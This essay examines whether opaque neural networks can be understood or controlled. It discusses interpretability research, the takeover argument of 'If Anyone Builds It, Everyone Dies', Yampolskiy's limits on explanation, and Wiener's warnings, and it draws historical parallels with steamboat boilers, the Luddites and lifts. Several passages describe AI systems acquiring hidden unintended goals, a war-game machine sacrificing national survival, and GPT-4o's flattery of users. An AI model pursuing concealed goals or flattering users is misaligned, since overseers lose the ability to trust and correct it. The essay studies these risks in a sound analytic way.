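# Whether people can understand or control AI systems they cannot read

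## The objection, the reply and the terms they need

Most of what people now call artificial intelligence runs on neural networks. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The output depends on the numbers the program multiplies by, which are called weights. Engineers decide how to arrange the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights. The result is a program that nobody wrote and nobody can fully explain. Some people conclude that building such systems is reckless. Others reply that people have often made a technology safer while understanding only part of it. Both sides use words like "understand" and "control" loosely, so much of the dispute depends on what those words mean.

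### How training works and what it leaves behind

A language model starts with random weights, so its first outputs are gibberish. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next word and works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made that word more likely. It then moves every weight a tiny step in the better direction. If L is the error and w is a weight, the new weight is w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts the number of repetitions in the billions, and *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes runs that last months and take in trillions of words. Later rounds of training adjust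 the weights again to favour answers that human raters or automatic checks approve of.

No one writes down a rule for answering questions at any point in this procedure. Developers design the training process but almost never know what mechanisms come out of it, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the work to gardening, where you can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the plant works.

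Yet anyone who has the finished network's weights can print out every one of them. They can also record the activations, which are the numbers the network's units produce while it handles a particular input. *The Story So Far*, an introduction on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that someone who can see all of this must still reverse-engineer the network to learn how it works.

The numbers in a language model, called weights, are hard to interpret because they come without labels. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, they write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of each number in the program, and roughly what would happen if it were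 changed. The engineers had put each number there for a purpose, whereas nobody put any particular weight into a language model for a purpose.

Guessing the mechanism from the behaviour is not much safer. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who saw only the correct answers would have assumed that the fish models relied on the appearance of the fish.

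Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover the steps a network computes, part by part. A neuron is one computing unit of a network and produces a single number for each input. A feature is a concept or property that the network represents in its activations, such as "this is a date". A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated features. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network spreads its features over shared neurons.

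Researchers therefore use other tools, including probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to detect one chosen property in the activations. It can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a longer list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. A person or another AI then tries to work out what each feature represents. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can reveal features that researchers did not know to look for, but the list they have to interpret is long.

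### Access, prediction, understanding and control

Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, describes a university talk whose speaker said that AIs are black boxes because no one fully understands them. Henry, an amateur researcher, objected that this confuses not understanding a system with being unable to look inside it. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot look inside it, while a company that holds the weights can, though it does not yet fully understand what it sees. Henry notes that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. The distinction is fair, but access alone does not stop a system from being a black box to the company. For safety, what matters is whether the person relying on a system understands how it works. The system is a black box to that person if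 they see only its inputs and outputs, or if they see its internals but cannot make sense of them.

Prediction is a separate matter, and a person may predict an outcome without predicting any of the steps that lead to it. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat any human, but could not say which moves it will play.

Full understanding of a system would be an account complete enough to predict its behaviour in every relevant situation. Partial understanding is a true account of some parts or behaviours that leaves others unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as more precise control. Under this definition, a researcher who can use that knowledge to fix one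 fault can claim some understanding of the network, even if they cannot explain the rest of its behaviour.

Control is the ability to keep a system's behaviour within chosen limits and to correct or stop it in time. People sometimes have control without understanding. In 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recounts that people at the company noticed the flattery in the model's answers, traced its causes by informal analysis, and changed the later training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody had to find the responsible weights. People can also understand a system without being able to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that being able to read an AI's thoughts would not by itself enable someone to rearrange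 them.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter to the knowledge it yields. The process is essentially opaque if the person is by nature unable to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which run too many calculations, too fast, for any group of people to follow. By that standard a language model also seems essentially opaque, since no one will ever work through its arithmetic line by line.

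But the definition counts only the elements that matter, and Humphreys allowed that these vary with the process and even with the person. One reader of a proof, for example, needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Humphreys also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and you would still have to find the temperature and the turbulence in it. Physicists have those concepts for water. Interpretability researchers hope that comparable concepts exist for networks, but how much of a network's behaviour they could cover is an open question.

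Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to today's models and makes it relative to the person responsible for a decision, who must be able to survey the steps in time. When the philosopher Kenny Easwaran remarked that reliance on human experts is opaque in the same way, Schliesser agreed. Schliesser worries more about learning from accidents. Investigators of an air crash can work back from the flight recorder and the wreckage to a cause, but after a failure that involves a language model, they may never be confident which internal states led to the bad output. Schliesser also reports an observation by George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, that in aviation, being unable to rule out a cause can be reason enough to guard against it. This approach allows people to act sensibly on partial understanding,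 as long as investigators can list the candidate causes.

### The objection to building

Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. No one understands how these systems work.
2. People cannot reliably control what they do not understand.
3. A failure of control could be grave and irreversible.
4. So building these systems is reckless.

The strongest recent statement of the objection is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, rather than today's models. Kraus's review quotes its central claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with techniques or understanding remotely like today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Soares stated the same condition on the podcast Clearer Thinking, naming both modern methods and the current "lack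 of understanding".

The book's argument relies on developers' ignorance at two points, in setting an AI's goals and in checking them. Training selects for outward behaviour, so developers cannot directly install the goal they want. In the book's analogy, evolution favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and it did so by giving them a taste for sugar. Their descendants then invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but provides no energy. Likewise, an AI that behaved well in training might, once it gained new powers, turn out to have a goal its developers did not intend. Developers could not check for this beforehand, because no one can read an AI's goals from its weights.

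The argument needs "understands" to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means full understanding, the first premise is hard to deny, but the second is much less obvious. People plausibly cannot control something they know nothing about, but they may be able to control something they know only in part.

Yudkowsky gives a small counterexample. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce gathered statistics on which sentences most strongly activated each position in a small language model, and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the researchers asked the model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, it answered 9.11. Some of the strongest activations were associated with the attacks of 11 September, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.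 Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that anyone could have fixed such a bug in a five-line program. The researchers corrected only one harmless error, for which everybody knew the right answer, but they did it by using a partial understanding of the model.

Kraus mainly doubts the third premise. Kraus argues that nobody has settled how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether a misdirected superintelligence would actually defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds one. Evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes, whereas AI developers can do all three. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to test safely tells you little about one strong enough to kill everybody, much as tests on Earth do not settle how a spacecraft will fare near Mars. Kraus finds no good reason in the book for such a sharp division between weak and strong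 AI. This is probably the deepest disagreement, because if capabilities grow gradually, people can learn from each failure before the next system arrives, and partial understanding has time to accumulate.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had earlier tried to show that the first premise will always hold. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines two limits. Unexplainability means that no explanation of certain decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. The claims concern superintelligent systems acting without restriction in new domains; Yampolskiy accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is perfectly explainable. He treats unpredictability as a separate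 matter.

The paper's example is a lender's network that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. If the system names only the two most important facts, its explanation is inaccurate because it leaves out 98 others that also counted. If it reports all hundred with every weight, it has only copied out the model. One could turn any network into a huge tree of "if" statements that people could read but not understand. Yampolskiy then treats explanation as a form of lossless compression, since a useful explanation must be shorter than the model and keep everything relevant. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without loss. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no accurate explanation shorter than the model.

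The counting is correct, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion. It shows that incompressible strings exist, not that the decisions people care about are among them. Like Rice's theorem and other in-principle limits on programs, it concerns the general case. The conclusion also depends heavily on requiring explanations to be completely accurate. A rejected applicant may only want to know whether a higher income would have changed the answer, and a regulator whether the network used a forbidden fact. Both questions have exact answers that leave most of the model unexplained. The law already requires mortgage lending decisions to be explainable, and Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, cites this as one reason interpretability is urgent.

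*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses both limits in a broader argument against the possibility of human control. There, the limits support the objection's first premise for some future systems. The step from "not completely explainable" to "not controllable" still needs a separate argument.

### Wiener's version

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had made the objection without that first premise. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by attacking the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course.

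Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weighting, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also periodically reviews the record of past games and resets the weightings to those that fit best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. The programmer had supplied the list of factors and could inspect it at any time, but Wiener wrote that the technique still deprives the designer of an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. In modern training, no one supplies even the list of factors.

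Wiener then concedes that people will perhaps comprehend, "sooner or later", the behaviour of any machine they can build. But they may not do so until after the machine has finished its task, or even for years or generations, and criticism would then come too late to protect anyone. People need to understand the machine as quickly as it acts. Wiener compares them to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car may already have hit a wall.

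People who can stop a machine may still lack the feedback they need to know when to do so. Wiener compares them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he gets no signals about their position. The sorcerer's apprentice, who has set a broom to carrying water, might drown while looking up the charm that stops it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt with a stock of unsold bottles before discovering that production should have ended six months earlier. Wiener's gravest example is a learning machine in charge of nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concludes that if people cannot effectively interfere once a machine has started, they had better be quite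 sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

This is a better argument than one from permanent mystery, because it holds however much science progresses, if the progress comes too late. But it applies only where the action is fast or irrevocable, or where nobody is receiving the right signals. The bottle factory fits the last description. Its owner needed a stock count rather than a theory of the machinery, so a simple measurement is sometimes enough. Wiener agreed with other scientists that incomplete knowledge is better than none, and denied only that this always justifies rushing to use the powers such knowledge brings.

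### Objections to the research, and Potts's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is reckless to build these systems, but they still want more research into how they work. They once advised a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way, and they say they would give the same advice today. Their complaint is that the field is too far behind. They guess that it is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be.

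Others object to the research itself, some on the grounds that it cannot succeed. Yampolskiy's limits would support this objection for complete explanations. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, holds a milder version. Introducing an interview with him, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. If he is right, safety plans that require full understanding are in trouble, but it remains open how much a partial reading could do.

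The other complaint is that the research reassures people wrongly. False comfort is a rise in confidence in a system caused by an explanation that gives no good evidence the system is safe. The If Anyone Builds It site gives an example. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Nanda responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later admitted, when pressed, that it was not true. The researchers had made no such claim, so the comfort came from what investors said about their work. Outsiders struggle to catch such errors because checking a claim about a mechanism inside a network takes specialist work, whereas a layperson can read the questions and answers in a behavioural test and form a view. The two complaints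 are also in some tension, because research that visibly failed would comfort nobody, so the risk of false comfort comes from research that partly succeeds.

Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, answered the sceptics one by one in August 2025. To those who think meaningful interpretability is impossible, he replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, which ought to make them easier to study than living things, and that biologists do not give up. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison to argue the opposite. They note that biologists cannot read out every atom at will but still know more about their subject than interpretability researchers know about AI, which suggests that understanding AI is hard. Both can be right, because good access makes experiments easier to run but does not guarantee that there is a simple answer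 to find.

Potts gives examples to answer the charge that the research has produced nothing useful. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus devised a method for tracing an image classifier's decisions and used it to build one of the best classifiers of the time. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, led to better designs for another family of language models. The analysis was useful in both cases even though nobody fully understood the networks. But the examples are mostly of models becoming more capable, and a reader who thinks that building them is reckless will not count that as a benefit.

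Potts largely concedes the point on safety, judging that the gains so far had come mainly from behavioural testing, adjustments to training and sound software design. The flattery episode, Potts says, would have been a success story for interpretability if interpretability had played a part in it. The episode counts against the objection's second premise, because OpenAI corrected a fault whose mechanism nobody had located. But ordinary users could see that fault and the company could undo it, so the episode offers little guidance about a fault that a model conceals or one that does its damage at once.

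If their livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to provoke bad behaviour. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, expecting such tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. There were signs of this by September 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that alignment auditing, or checking models for unwanted aims, "is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. In the same article, Google DeepMind describes its interpretability tools as a way to find discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. A tool that did this dependably would be useful even if most of the network remained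 unexplained, because it could catch a fault that the model's answers do not show.

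## Steam boilers, used for decades before their explosions were understood

Engineers on nineteenth-century American steamboats could watch the fire, take the boiler apart and put it back together, but for decades nobody knew for certain why one boiler burst and another did not. People kept building them, and thousands of passengers and crew died. The case is a fair first test of the claim that building what you do not understand is reckless.

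James Watt ran his engines on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi) and opposed higher pressures because he thought the risk of explosion was unacceptable. Soon after Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England designed high-pressure engines. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, tells this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a 1992 paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

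The new engines suited the Mississippi and the Ohio, where a boat had to be light enough for shallow water and powerful enough for fast currents. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, puts their pressures at 50 to 125 psi at first and above 200 psi by the mid-1850s. A typical boiler was a long iron cylinder over a fire, with walls at most about a quarter of an inch thick. Tubes called flues carried the hot gases through the water inside. The water had to cover the flues to keep the iron from overheating, and it covered them by about an inch on a steamboat, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive boiler.

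The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the *Washington*, near Marietta, Ohio, in June 1816. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 explosions on western waters over the next three decades and 45 in the rest of the country. The *Aetna* blew up in New York Harbor in 1824, killing 13 people. An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps 60 at Memphis in 1830, and one on the *Moselle* killed at least 150 near Cincinnati in April 1838. For the whole country up to 1848, the US Commissioner of Patents arrived at 2,562 deaths in 233 explosions, and the historian Louis Hunter at about 3,270 deaths. The economist David Denault later checked the old newspaper counts against shipping registers and arrived at 2,221.

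### The theories and the experiments

Engineers and professors had several explanations for the explosions. Some thought that water touching red-hot iron broke down into its elements and that the hydrogen then exploded; witnesses had reported a blue flame. Some blamed electricity. Many blamed low water, which left the flues uncovered until the iron weakened. Others thought boilers exploded when cold water reached the overheated iron or steam and flashed into more steam than the boiler could hold. This could happen on a steamboat if passengers crowded to one side, making water run out of the higher boilers and then rush back when the boat righted itself.

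The disagreement mattered because the theories implied contradictory responses. If low water was the danger, an engineer should pump more in at once, but if the danger was water flashing into steam on hot metal, pumping might kill everyone aboard. James Renwick, a professor at Columbia College in New York, even thought that opening the safety valve could set off an explosion, because the sudden drop in pressure would make the water foam up against the hot metal and flash into steam faster than the valve could release it.

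In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical use of science, set up a committee to investigate boiler explosions. The committee had no money for experiments and planned to send out questionnaires. Samuel Ingham, the Secretary of the Treasury, read about the project in a newspaper and offered funds. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor and great-grandson of Benjamin Franklin, drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500, and Ingham agreed to pay. This was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

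Bache's group built a small glass boiler with brass ends, so that they could watch the water, and a larger iron one in a brick furnace, both fitted with thermometers and gauges. They also blew up boilers in a quarry outside the city. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) summarises the beliefs that the experiments overturned. Water did not decompose into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler, which refuted the hydrogen theory. Injecting water into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further. Western boatmen believed that only a sudden surge in pressure could cause a violent explosion, but in the quarry the experimenters raised the pressure gradually and the boiler still exploded violently.

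They did not rule out every version of the flash theory. Walter Johnson, the group's chemist, plunged red-hot iron into water and found that nine pounds of iron produced about one pound of steam. He calculated that this could create a pressure of 906 psi in a typical boiler. Water might therefore be dangerous when it hit a large mass of red-hot metal, even though it was harmless when it hit hot steam. Johnson also led a second group, which measured how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper.

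When the Institute reported to Congress in 1836 and 1837, it still could not explain every explosion. According to Leveson, nobody understood the dynamics of steam generation until well after the middle of the century. But the Institute had discredited some of the exotic theories and directed attention to ordinary matters such as the quality of the iron, the water level and the competence of the crew. It found, for example, that the taps engineers used to judge the water level did not show it accurately. The historian John G. Burke notes that a glass tube was much more reliable if kept clean. The Institute recommended inspecting and certifying boilers, setting minimum standards for equipment and crews, and punishing violations.

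### Why the safety devices failed

Steamboats already carried safety valves, which open when the pressure reaches a set limit. But the limit was set for sound iron, and a boiler weakened by overheating could burst below it. Engineers also tied or weighted the valves shut, partly to win races. According to a letter in the Institute's journal, one captain jumped onto the valve and swore he would beat the other boat or blow up. Engineers also did it for safety, because a boat that lost power in a fast current could hit the rocks. Bernhardt reports that far more passengers had drowned in such accidents than had died in explosions.

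The fusible plug, a piece of lead and tin alloy that covered a hole in the boiler, responded to heat instead. It melted at a chosen temperature to let the steam out. France had required such plugs since 1823. But a melted plug left a riverboat without power until the boiler had cooled and someone had fitted a new one. Bache's group also discovered that steam pressure squeezed some of the metal out of the alloy, which changed its melting point, so a plug that was accurate when new might later fail to melt in time. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a metal tube that exposed it to the heat but not the pressure.

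Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son, developed this idea into a "safety guard" that sounded an alarm, and by 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats. The engineers called it "humbug" and fought it until the inspectors quietly gave it up in the early 1860s. Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well. It was an early example of false comfort, because the Treasury had trusted it more for the alloy's scientific reputation than for how the device performed on the river.

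Leveson gives two reasons why the early safety devices did not end the explosions: engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler, and they designed for careful, capable operators, when the actual operators had little training and good reasons to override the equipment. Better knowledge of steam would have helped only with the first problem.

The "doctor pump", one of the most useful devices, required very little theory. It kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat was docked. Earlier pumps ran off the main engine and stopped whenever the boat did, while the fires kept burning. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Engineers had long known that low water and explosions went together, even when they were wrong about the reason. The doctor pump came into wide use in the years just before 1852.

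### Two laws

The *Moselle* disaster led the House of Representatives to pass the Steamboat Act of 1838, the first federal safety regulation. Inspectors had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria to apply. Their only income from the job was the $5 a visit that the boat's owner paid them. Most inspections were perfunctory, and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little from the outside of a boiler. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few people sued.

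The Act of 1852 created the Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors could order changes and license engineers and pilots. The Act also required reliable feed water, iron plates stamped with their quality, and safety valves, one of them in a locked case. Above all, inspectors had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test every year, filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler leaks or splits without much violence in this test, because cold water, unlike steam, hardly expands when it escapes.

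This test shows that partial understanding can be enough. The inspector does not need to know whether the maker used bad iron or rust has thinned the plates, because either fault may show up when the pressure rises. The test cannot protect a boiler that later runs short of water, so the law dealt with feed water separately. Inspectors did not strictly enforce the legal limit on working pressure. Langlois and colleagues give that limit as 110 psi and Bernhardt gives it as 150, but Bernhardt adds that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold boats to 170.

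### Did the law make the difference?

Burke's article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) gives the standard account: lawmakers trusted boat owners to protect the public out of self-interest, deaths mounted, and the country slowly accepted that the government had to step in. Langlois and colleagues questioned Burke's assumption that safety was out of control before the government acted. Burke had relied on counts of explosions and deaths. Langlois and colleagues divided Denault's revised counts by the distance that passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year.

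The table uses their figures at ten-year intervals. Multiplying their rates by their estimates of traffic gives the number of explosions and deaths.

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 30 | 60 |
| 1835 | 409 | 9 | 100 | 24 |
| 1845 | 1,031 | 13 | 84 | 8 |
| 1855 | 2,419 | 7 | 52 | 2 |

Boiler explosions on steamboats roughly tripled between 1825 and 1845, as newspaper readers had noticed, but traffic grew twentyfold, so the risk from boilers per mile travelled fell by more than 80 per cent. By the 1840s, that risk was of the same order as the risk per mile in a car for much of the twentieth century. However, the car figures are per vehicle rather than per person, and the steamboat figure excludes other dangers such as sinking and fire.

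To separate the effect of the laws from this trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the years 1825 to 1860. With r as the number of explosions per million person-miles, it is

ln r = −18.86 − 0.176T + 1.75 ln A + 4.13 ln W − 1.05R

where T is time, A is the average age of the fleet (a stand-in for worn boilers), W is the average number of people aboard, and R is 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. The last term is the one that matters here. Since e^−1.05 is about 0.35, the explosion rate after the 1852 law was about 65 per cent lower than the other factors would have led one to expect. The corresponding estimate for deaths is a drop of more than 80 per cent, but that equation fits the data much less well, because a single disaster can dominate a year. A similar term for the 1838 law was never statistically significant.

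They then tested other dates for the break. It was not significant when they moved it to 1848 or 1850, and it was weaker at 1854 or 1856. They also projected the trend from before the law into later years. The projected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. On these figures, the law brought forward an improvement, much of which might have come later anyway, but many people would have died in the meantime. By their data, explosions killed about 1,190 people in the eight years up to 1852 and about 580 in the next eight, even though people travelled about 70 per cent further.

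The evidence for the law's effect is good but not conclusive. Glass gauges, wrought-iron boiler heads and doctor pumps all spread at about the same time, and their effects cannot be fully separated from those of the inspections using only thirty-six yearly observations. The data come from Denault's earlier dissertation, which, in Bernhardt's reading, does not show that the inspection service reduced deaths at all.

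Langlois and colleagues also suggest that the government may have done more for safety by funding and publishing research than by regulating. This is the weakest part of their paper, because no variable in their equation measures research. They point out that the separate printing of the Institute's report ran to only 500 copies and that few rivermen knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000. This wider circulation might help to explain the improvement after 1849, but most of the fall in the table came earlier. Hunter's explanation, which they quote, fits that earlier period better. He credited anonymous craftsmen and foremen who machined a shaft more precisely or changed a boiler so that the crew could clean it in three hours rather than six. These workers made boilers safer by fixing what went wrong, often without a correct theory of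 the cause.

The 1852 law did not cover boilers on land, so they make a rough comparison. Britain enforced high standards in the later nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) did not publish its first boiler code until 1914, and some manufacturers and railway managers opposed it even then, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

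### Boilers and software

Leveson retold this history as a warning to programmers. Methods for writing software had lagged behind computers, just as boilers had lagged behind the engines they fed. In both fields, people designed safety measures before they understood the failures. Her best example is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a thousand runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together in only about three runs in a million. Experiments had cast doubt on that independence, since different programmers can make the same mistakes, but aircraft makers were still relying on the method to claim extreme reliability.

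Leveson preferred the approach of Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor who thought high-voltage current dangerous and designed safety devices for it, to that of Watt and Edison, who campaigned against the technologies they feared. For computers in dangerous machines, she advised engineers to keep programs simple and to keep a separate safeguard that does not depend on the software. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted the software. They put hardware protection back only after seven accidents with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

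Only part of this advice applies to AI. A company can put independent limits around a language model, such as a program that blocks certain actions whatever the model outputs. But it cannot keep the model simple, because training produces the complexity. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the hydrostatic test. Pressure is a single quantity, so a boiler that holds at 150 psi will also hold at 100 if its condition has not changed. No one has a comparable scale for the situations a model may meet, so a model that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one.

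Boilers and AI systems differ most in how people learn from their failures. An exploding boiler wrecked one boat and sometimes damaged others nearby. Everyone knew at once that it had failed, and the wreckage held clues. According to Electric Scotland, the engineer William Fairbairn examined a boiler that burst in Halifax, England, in 1850 and traced the explosion to one weak part. Marten, a British boiler inspector of the period, argued that accurate records of explosions dispel false theories and serve engineers as precedents serve lawyers. Seeing failures is not always enough, though. The hydrogen theory survived years of explosions until a controlled experiment disproved it, and Bache could run that experiment because he could accept the boiler's destruction.

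Some AI failures, such as GPT-4o's flattery, are just as visible, but the objection concerns failures that people would not notice in time or could not recover from. A fault in a widely used model is present in every copy at once, whereas some of a boiler's defects were particular to it. Leveson herself warned that where computers control systems capable of large-scale destruction, "even a few accidents may be disastrous". Her 2004 paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, added that engineers must put more effort into preventing the first accident, since they can no longer rely only on learning from past ones. Boilers became safer through hundreds of accidents, so their history offers no reassurance about such systems.

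Hunter thought the death toll was not excessive, given that steamboats helped open up the West and the region depended on them. But many of the deaths were avoidable. In 1817 a panel for the Philadelphia city council could not settle why boilers exploded, but it still knew enough to recommend good precautions: two safety valves, one of them locked, and a pressure test like the one gunsmiths used on barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice, and Congress did not require the locked valve and the test until 1852. Owners were reckless to run boilers without these precautions for 35 years, and lawmakers were reckless to allow it. The lack of a theory gave them an excuse, because many scientists and engineers argued that boilers should not be regulated until the explosions had been explained.

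## The Luddites and the driverless lift

People were right to fear boiler explosions. Those who think the fear of opaque AI is misplaced prefer to cite the Luddites, whose name now means anyone who dislikes new technology, and the passengers who would not ride in a lift without an operator. Neither history quite fits the usual story, in which both groups feared a machine they did not understand and turned out to be wrong.

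### What the Luddites broke

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a legendary leader, Ned Ludd. The movement began with stockingers, who knitted stockings on frames around Nottingham. A Murray State University web page by Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, describes the first attacks. In February 1811, stockingers broke into workshops and removed the jack wires from wide knitting frames, which disabled the frames without wrecking them. On 11 March, after a peaceful gathering in Nottingham, they smashed frames in the village of Arnold.

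The Luddites knew the stocking frame well. William Lee had invented it in 1589, and many Luddites were highly skilled machine operators, according to ArtsJournal's *What the Original Luddites Were Really Against (And Who Was Ludd, Anyway?)*.

The Luddites objected to how employers used the wide frame. A skilled stockinger knitted each stocking to shape in one piece. The wide frame produced a large sheet of fabric that could be cut up and sewn into stockings, which was six times faster, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2022). These "cut-ups" tended to fall apart. Employers could also give the work to "colts", younger and cheaper workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship. The journalist Richard Conniff, quoted in The Dish's *The Luddite Myth* (2011), writes that the Luddites attacked only manufacturers who used machines in "a fraudulent and deceitful manner" to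 get around standard labour practices.

Wages were an issue from the start. The February raids followed the collapse of a wage agreement with the hosiers, the merchants who employed the stockingers, according to History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, whose work the article discusses, found that workers were not particularly hostile to new machines that did not leave them worse off. He called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

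Some workers did want some machines banned, so Binfield's statement that the protesters were "totally fine with machines" is too sweeping for the whole period. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* recounts how, over several decades, Parliament repealed laws that regulated wages and apprenticeships and banned certain labour-saving machines, despite repeated appeals from workers. The movement also varied by region. The University of Cambridge (2012) describes how about 150 armed men attacked a Huddersfield mill in April 1812, and reports research questioning whose views the Luddites represented.

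Still, the Luddites' known grievances were about pay, quality and who did the work, not about machines being mysterious. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made frame-breaking a capital offence. Later generations grew much richer, partly because of mechanised industry, but a stockinger in 1811 could still have been right about his own wages.

### How lifts lost their operators

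The lift is a better example of the public distrusting a machine. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), a story on American public radio, tells the popular version, in which the driverless lift arrived in 1900 and people walked in, saw no operator and walked straight out. In 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators brought the city to a standstill. Building owners demanded a change, and the industry used advertisements, a soothing recorded voice and a red stop button to win the public over, more than fifty years after the driverless lift was introduced.

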